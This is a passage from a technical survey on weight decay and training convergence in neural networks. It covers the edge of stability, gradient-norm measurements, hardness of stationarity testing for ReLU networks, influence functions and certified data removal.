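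One conjecture, which has not been proved, is that weight decay stops the training loss from falling to zero while the step size is large, so the gradient noise persists. This noise would then act like a penalty on the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, much as label noise does in the theorem of Damian and colleagues. In experiments on Tiny ImageNet, these derivatives shrank as ηλ, the product of the step size and the decay coefficient, increased, but the test error was lowest at an intermediate value of ηλ.

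D'Angelo and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 language model for 50,000 steps, seeing most text only once. Without weight decay, the loss on new text was almost equal to the training loss, so there was little overfitting to prevent. Decay of 0.1 or 0.3 still lowered the final training loss. They attribute this to the effective learning rate η/‖w‖, which is higher when decay keeps the weights small. In 32-bit arithmetic, a run without decay reproduced the whole training curve of a run with decay when its learning-rate schedule was chosen to match this ratio.

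In lower-precision bfloat16, the matched runs diverged. In a separate test with longer texts and a step size of 0.001, all three bfloat16 runs without decay diverged, while runs with decay remained stable. Decay therefore helped keep these bfloat16 runs stable in a way that the learning-rate schedule did not replace.

Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, studied stability under large steps by training networks with full gradients on a subset of CIFAR-10. They tracked the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of L. In unpenalised training, sharpness often rises to about 2/η and then hovers there, which is called the edge of stability. A penalty adds λ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, so one would expect the sharpness of L to stop at 2/η − λ.

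For a fully connected network with η = 0.02 and λ = 0.02, this predicts 99.98, but the sharpness settled near 80. In convolutional networks it still rose to about 2/η, but decay damped its oscillations. In both cases, decay delayed the start of the unstable phase. The explanation starts from the rate at which the sharpness S changes under gradient flow,

dS/dt = −⟨∇S, ∇L⟩ − λ⟨∇S, w⟩.

The first term normally raises the sharpness. If the second term outweighs the first, the sharpness stops rising before it reaches 2/η − λ. Even at this lower sharpness, the training loss rose at some steps, so sharpness below the usual limit did not mean that training was stable.

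Decay also affects how training settings carry over from small models to large ones. The maximal update parameterisation (µP) scales learning rates with width so that each step changes a layer's outputs by a similar amount at any width. *Weight Decay may matter more than µP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2026), a large empirical study, found that the assumptions behind µP hold only briefly at the start of training, and that weight decay keeps the updates consistent across widths after that. This may be because the relative change per step at equilibrium, √(2ηλ), does not depend on width.

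The λ that gives the lowest pretraining loss may not give the best performance after fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) finds that language models pretrained with larger decay gain more from fine-tuning. Some of these models had a higher loss after pretraining but performed better after fine-tuning. The paper also finds that decay reduces overfitting to the training data. This seems to conflict with the conclusion of D'Angelo and colleagues that decay does not act as a regulariser in language models, although they tested one small model trained for roughly a single pass over its data.

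### Assumptions that fail in practice

Most of the earlier theorems assume that training follows the gradient of F, sometimes with added noise, which AdamW, Muon and Lion do not do. SGD would satisfy this assumption, but F would still have no minimiser in a network with scale-invariant layers. A theorem for such networks would need to show that something else converges, such as the direction of the weights in each normalised layer.

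Many proofs for discrete steps also require the step size η to be small compared with the inverse of the curvature. At the edge of stability, the curvature is close to 2/η, so these proofs no longer guarantee that each step lowers the objective.

The GPT-2 runs differ from the theory in two further ways. The step size peaks at 0.0006 and falls tenfold along a cosine curve, so with λ = 0.1 the sum of ηλ over 50,000 steps is about 1.65. Decay alone would leave the starting weights at 19% of their original size, so the slow phase, which takes several multiples of 1/(ηλ) steps, is far from complete. The model also processes about 3.3 billion tokens with only 124 million weights. It is not overparameterised for this data and cannot be expected to interpolate it, so theorems that start from an exact fit do not apply.

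## Measuring how close a trained network is to a minimiser

When no theorem covers a training run, one can still measure how close the trained network's weights w are to a regularised minimiser, using four quantities: the objective gap, the gradient norm, the distance to the nearest minimiser, and the distance between the trained network's predictions on the training data and that minimiser's. A small enough gradient guarantees that the other three are small in ridge regression, but not in a neural network.

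### Four measures on a two-neuron network

The earlier three-point example has inputs 1, 2 and −1, two ReLU neurons and λ = 0.1. We write the weights as (u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂), where u is a neuron's incoming weight and a its outgoing weight. One minimiser is (0.990, 0.990, −0.949, −0.949), and swapping the neurons gives the other. The table compares each of four networks with its nearest minimiser.

| Weights | Objective gap | Gradient norm | Distance in weights | Distance in predictions |
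|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons swapped: (−0.949, −0.949, 0.990, 0.990) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First neuron rescaled: (1.980, 0.495, −0.949, −0.949) | 0.110 | 0.21 | 1.11 | 0 |
| Spurious local minimum: (0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7) | 0.405 | 0 | 2.37 | 0.90 |
| All weights zero | 2.806 | 0 | 1.94 | 2.37 |

The objective gap, F(w) − F*, is the most informative of the four measures, but the minimum F* is unknown. Since F* is never negative, the gap is at most F(w). If F_best is the best value from any other run, the gap is at least F(w) − F_best, though this lower bound can be far from the upper one.

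Computing the gradient norm takes one pass over the data. In the table, the norm is zero at a global minimum, a spurious local minimum and a saddle, and the only network with a non-zero gradient has the smallest non-zero gap. For a smooth network, a negative eigenvalue of the Hessian would reveal a saddle, but no local calculation can distinguish a spurious local minimum from a global one.

The gradient norm also depends on how the weights are scaled. Rescaling a ReLU neuron changes the loss gradient without changing the network's function. If the incoming weights grow by some factor, their gradient shrinks by the same factor. The same happens in a scale-invariant layer, where ‖w‖‖∇L‖ is a better measure.

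Distance in weights has to allow for swapped neurons. Otherwise the two minimisers would be 3.88 apart, twice the norm of either, although they differ only in the order of their neurons. Their midpoint outputs almost zero everywhere and has an objective of about 3. For one hidden layer, finding the best matching of neurons is a standard assignment problem, solvable in polynomial time. In deeper networks, the matchings of neighbouring layers affect each other, so one cannot solve them separately. In practice, there is usually no known minimiser to compare with.

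For the unpenalised loss, the network with rescaled neurons in the second row is as good as the minimiser, so one should balance each neuron's weights before comparing the two. For the regularised objective, the imbalance is a real error, though balancing the weights easily corrects it. In a scale-invariant layer, it makes sense to compare only the directions of the weights.

Distance in predictions misses this error completely, however large the imbalance.

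### Bounds that survive without convexity

Some of the conversions that hold for ridge regression need only smoothness. If the gradient of F changes at a bounded rate around w and the nearest minimiser, a small distance in weights still guarantees a small objective gap, and a small gap guarantees a small gradient. The reverse conversions need the PL inequality and quadratic growth. In most networks the PL inequality can hold only near the global minimisers, and we cannot tell from the gradient norm whether w is near one of them.

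For two-layer ReLU networks with the squared error, the gap also bounds the distance in predictions. Pilanci and Ergen's convex program implies that, for a wide enough network, F* is the minimum over output vectors z of ½‖z − y‖² + λR(z). Here λR(z) is the smallest penalty with which any network can produce the outputs z, and R is convex. The sum is strongly convex in z, so

½‖f(w) − f(w*)‖² ≤ F(w) − F*

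for every w and every minimiser w*. The last two rows of the table satisfy this with equality. The second row shows that there is no bound in the other direction.

### Checking stationarity at a kink

For ReLU networks the gradient may not even exist. F can have a kink wherever a neuron's input is exactly zero at a training point, and minimisers can lie at such kinks. Two definitions replace the condition of zero gradient:

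- A point is Clarke stationary if zero is a weighted average of limits of gradients at nearby points.
- A point is Fréchet stationary if the function does not fall, to first order, in any direction.

Every local minimum is Fréchet stationary, and every Fréchet stationary point is Clarke stationary. But a Clarke stationary point need not be Fréchet stationary. For example, x = 0 is a Clarke stationary point of −|x| because the slopes on either side average to zero, but it is not Fréchet stationary because the function falls at a nonzero rate in both directions.

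The usual chain rule can give wrong answers at a kink. The function |x| − |x| is zero everywhere, but combining the possible slopes of its two terms at x = 0 gives every value from −2 to 2. Tian and So (2023), in *Testing Stationarity Concepts for ReLU Networks*, showed that this makes stationarity hard to check in general. Testing whether a given point is approximately Fréchet stationary is co-NP-hard for piecewise linear functions, so no polynomial-time test exists unless P = NP. The same holds for the training loss of a shallow network with ReLU neurons, convolution and max-pooling (which keeps the largest of several values). The proof encodes 3-SAT and does not rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

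Checking stationarity is often easy for a plain two-layer ReLU network. For each neuron, the training points at which its input is exactly zero fall into two groups, according to whether the neuron's outgoing weight times the derivative of the loss is negative. Tian and So proved that the chain rule is exact for Clarke stationarity if and only if, for every neuron, the spans of the two groups share only the zero vector. Data in general position always satisfy this condition. When it holds, one can test stationarity by solving a small convex problem for each neuron. Tian and So's loss has no penalty, but weight decay is smooth, so it only adds λw to the subdifferential.

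An exact test is of little use in practice because training almost never lands exactly on a kink. For example, |x| has its minimum at 0, but its slope at x = 0.001 is still 1. Tian and So's robust test therefore moves the weights slightly before checking them. For a chosen radius δ, it looks for the nearest weights that set every very small neuron input to zero and keep the signs of the others. If these weights lie within δ of the originals, the test runs the exact test on them. When the original weights are close enough to an ε-stationary point, the robust test finds a point that is stationary to within ε plus a constant times δ, provided the span condition holds at both points. The right δ is unknown, but one can start at 1 and keep halving it. A positive result certifies a nearby stationary point, which may still be a saddle or a spurious minimum.

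Ye (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses*, asked whether checking becomes easy when there are few weights. With d weights and an input of length s, enumeration takes time s^O(d) for functions written as a maximum of minima. Deciding that a point is not a local minimum is W[1]-hard in d, which is evidence that the exponent must grow with d. The result extends to a family of small convolutional networks with one training example. The hardness carries over to the regularised objective because Ye tests the point where all trainable weights are zero, and the squared penalty has zero gradient there.

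Ye also proved that no deterministic algorithm has an exponent growing more slowly than d, assuming that finding k mutually connected nodes in a graph of N nodes takes time N^Ω(k). The Exponential Time Hypothesis would have implied this assumption, but since the hypothesis was refuted, the bound has rested on a separate conjecture, which is still open. Ye cites related lower bounds for verifying ReLU networks that assumed the hypothesis itself and have therefore lost that support. All these results concern worst cases, and Ye points out that specialised architectures or typical data may allow faster tests.

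### Gradient norms in large training runs

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, measured gradients in networks that did not fit their data exactly. They trained ResNet-101, an image classifier, on ImageNet for 90 passes over the data, dividing the step size by 10 every 30 passes. Within each stage the training loss levelled off, but the gradient norm stayed roughly constant. The norm also did not approach zero at constant step sizes of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and smaller steps led to larger gradients. Extending the run at 0.01 to 300 passes did not lower the norm. Transformer-XL, a language model trained on the WikiText-103 text collection, behaved the same way with constant and gradually falling step sizes.

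Sampling error does not explain these results. Zhang and colleagues estimated each ImageNet gradient from 160,000 images. Smaller samples overstate the gradient norm because noise adds to it. In their check, the estimate fell from 2.68 with the smallest sample to 0.70 with the largest, by which point it had almost stopped changing.

The measured gradient is that of the loss L, without the penalty. At a minimiser of the regularised objective F, ∇L equals −λw, so a non-zero ∇L does not by itself show that training missed a stationary point of F. It does show this for the scale-invariant convolution layers that make up most of ResNet-101, because ∇L is perpendicular to w there and adding λw can only make the gradient longer.

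In a further experiment, a ResNet could fit the CIFAR-10 training data, and its gradient norm did fall to zero. The negative result therefore applies to models that cannot fit their training data, whereas most convergence theorems assume models that can.

Zhang and colleagues propose a weaker notion of convergence, in which the weights keep moving but the distribution of the weights that training visits settles to an invariant one, meaning that another training step leaves it unchanged. Their example is gradient descent on 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂ at step size 0.04, twice the stability limit. The weights end up jumping among a few points. The time averages of the loss and the gradient norm converge, but the average gradient norm is not zero.

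Zhang and colleagues prove that the average change in a neural network's loss per step, over n steps, is of order 1/√n. This requires little more than a bounded loss, because the changes add up to the difference between the first loss and the last. The result is much weaker than convergence to an invariant distribution, and it does not bound the loss itself. Zhang and colleagues also cite a dynamical system in which time averages never converge.

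Without batch normalisation, the theorem also requires very small starting weights. The largest singular value of each of the L layers must be at most λ^(1/(L−2)), up to constants, which is the same threshold as for deep linear networks. If the singular values start strictly below this threshold, the weights shrink to zero. The condition with batch normalisation is much milder.

Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022), in *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge*, give some evidence for convergence on average. They trained four copies of the image classifier VGG16 on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. The weights followed very different paths, but the running averages of test accuracy approached the same value. Chandramoorthy and colleagues note that different weights can represent the same function, so a unique distribution of functions is more plausible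 than a unique distribution of weights.

More recent measurements come from the gradient norms that developers log on small batches during training. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, trained a 120-million-parameter language model on 200 billion tokens. The gradient norm more than doubled towards the end of training. The equilibrium for scale-invariant layers explains this, since it implies that

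‖gradient‖/‖w‖ ≈ √(2λ/η).

When the step size η falls tenfold, the equilibrium ratio rises by a factor of about 3.2. Reducing the weight decay in proportion to η keeps the ratio constant. In Defazio's experiments, this removed most of the increase and lowered the training loss. The same formula may explain why smaller step sizes led to larger gradients in the ResNet-101 runs.

The technical report of an open language model, *K2-V2* (2025), describes a different pattern, in which the gradient norm peaked about halfway through pre-training and then fell, but stayed above its initial level. Neither log can show how close training came to a stationary point, because noise dominates gradients on small batches and the size of a gradient depends on the norm of the weights.

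### Influence functions

Some methods assume that training has reached a minimiser. An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example were missing, without retraining. Let n be the number of examples, ∇ℓ(z) the gradient of the error on example z, and H the Hessian of F. Removing z changes the gradient of F by −∇ℓ(z)/n. If w is a minimiser and H is invertible, the new minimiser is therefore approximately

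w + H⁻¹∇ℓ(z)/n.

If training stopped early, reaching the new minimiser also requires the step −H⁻¹∇F(w), which does not depend on z or shrink as n grows. In Zhang and colleagues' measurements of ResNet-101, the gradient norm of the loss was about 0.7, and single-image gradients typically differed from the average by about 9. Removing one of ImageNet's 1.28 million images would therefore change the average gradient by about 9/1,280,000, or 0.000007. Before multiplication by H⁻¹, the remaining gradient can be about 100,000 times larger than this change.

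Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the difference between influence estimates and actual retraining into five parts:

- The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from scratch and continuing from the trained weights. It arises when there are many minimisers.
- The proximity gap comes from a damping term that makes H invertible and acts like a penalty on leaving the current weights.
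- The non-convergence gap comes from unfinished training.
- The linearisation error comes from replacing the true response to the removal with a linear approximation.
- The solver error comes from approximating H⁻¹.

All five gaps were small for penalised logistic regression trained to convergence, but the first three dominated for neural networks. The non-convergence gap was the largest in a two-layer transformer trained for 10 passes over its data. Longer training reduced this gap, and stronger weight decay reduced the total difference.

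Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions predict how the minimiser of a different objective responds when z is removed. They constructed this objective so that the current weights are already optimal, by penalising changes in the network's predictions and weights. For a small network trained on MNIST digits, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in test loss was 0.98 for this objective, 0.22 for continued training and −0.55 for retraining from scratch. They removed only 20 examples, one at a time, so the two low figures are imprecise.

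Newer methods avoid the need for a minimiser by differentiating through the whole training run. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that the final model depends only on how much weight each example has. They compute the exact derivative of a prediction with respect to these weights. When they removed random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For a 2-billion-parameter language model trained on instructions, it was 0.97. The predictions apply only to training with the same starting parameters and data order.

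The derivative is useful only if training responds smoothly to changes in the data. In one experiment in *MathaMAGICal* (2026), this depended on a small constant inside the square root of the Adam optimiser. With the constant at zero, the scores were not finite. At 10⁻⁶ their correlation with retraining was 0.96, but at 10⁻⁴ the model no longer learned arithmetic. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) extends the method to many predictions at once. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) instead estimates how removing examples changes the distribution of trained models.

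Researchers still use approximate influence functions for language models. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three of them by training GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. The examples with high influence scores were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern or fact.

### Certified data removal

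Certified removal is more demanding, because it must guarantee that a model reveals almost nothing about a deleted example. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) requires the probability of every possible outcome after removal to be within a factor of e^ε of its probability after retraining without the example.

When one training example is deleted from a penalised linear model, a single Newton step from the old minimiser approximates the new one. The gradient that remains after the step, called the gradient residual, can be bounded. In logistic regression with inputs of norm at most 1, the residual of the summed objective has norm at most 1/(λ²(n − 1)), where λ is the regularisation strength and n is the number of examples before deletion. With λ = 0.01 and n = 10,001, this bound is 1, or 0.0001 for the averaged objective. By strong convexity,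 the weights are then within 0.01 of those that exact retraining would give. For ridge regression, the Newton step gives the retrained weights exactly.

A small residual is not enough for certification, because its direction can reveal the deleted example. For instance, if each example in a linear regression affects only its own weight, any trace left in that weight shows that the example was in the training data. Guo and colleagues hide the residual by adding a random linear term to the training loss, with a size proportional to the bound on the residual.

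Their theorem assumes that the original training reached the exact minimiser. On a quadratic objective, the Newton step removes the example's influence but leaves any residual gradient from the original training, so incomplete training requires more noise. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) reports the residual after different lengths of training. For a neural network, the residual no longer bounds the distance to a retrained model, because the retrained model may have ended near a different minimum.

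*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) lists the assumptions that earlier methods for non-convex losses made, including a smooth loss and, in some cases, a unique minimiser. Its own method, which needs neither of these, continues training on the data left after deletion, limits the size of each gradient and adds Gaussian noise at every step. The noise makes the result nearly independent of the starting weights, so the original training need not have converged. The guarantee compares this result with what the same procedure would produce from a model that never saw the deleted data.

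The procedure makes the model less accurate. Suppose ε = 1, the guarantee may fail with probability 10⁻⁵, and the procedure first scales the weights down to norm 1. With 1,000 steps and the step size that Koloskova and colleagues suggest, their simplest bound requires noise with a standard deviation of 0.64 in every weight at every step. They use a tighter bound in practice. With weight decay, the influence of the starting weights fades exponentially, but the version of the theorem for that case requires ηλ to be between ½ and 1. In the GPT-2 runs of the last section, ηλ was at most 0.00006.

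Noisy fine-tuning has become the usual approach for non-convex models, according to the survey *SoK* (2026). *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) adds the noise to one block of weights at a time to limit the loss of accuracy. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) fixes a gap in an earlier proof about the error of convex models on new data.
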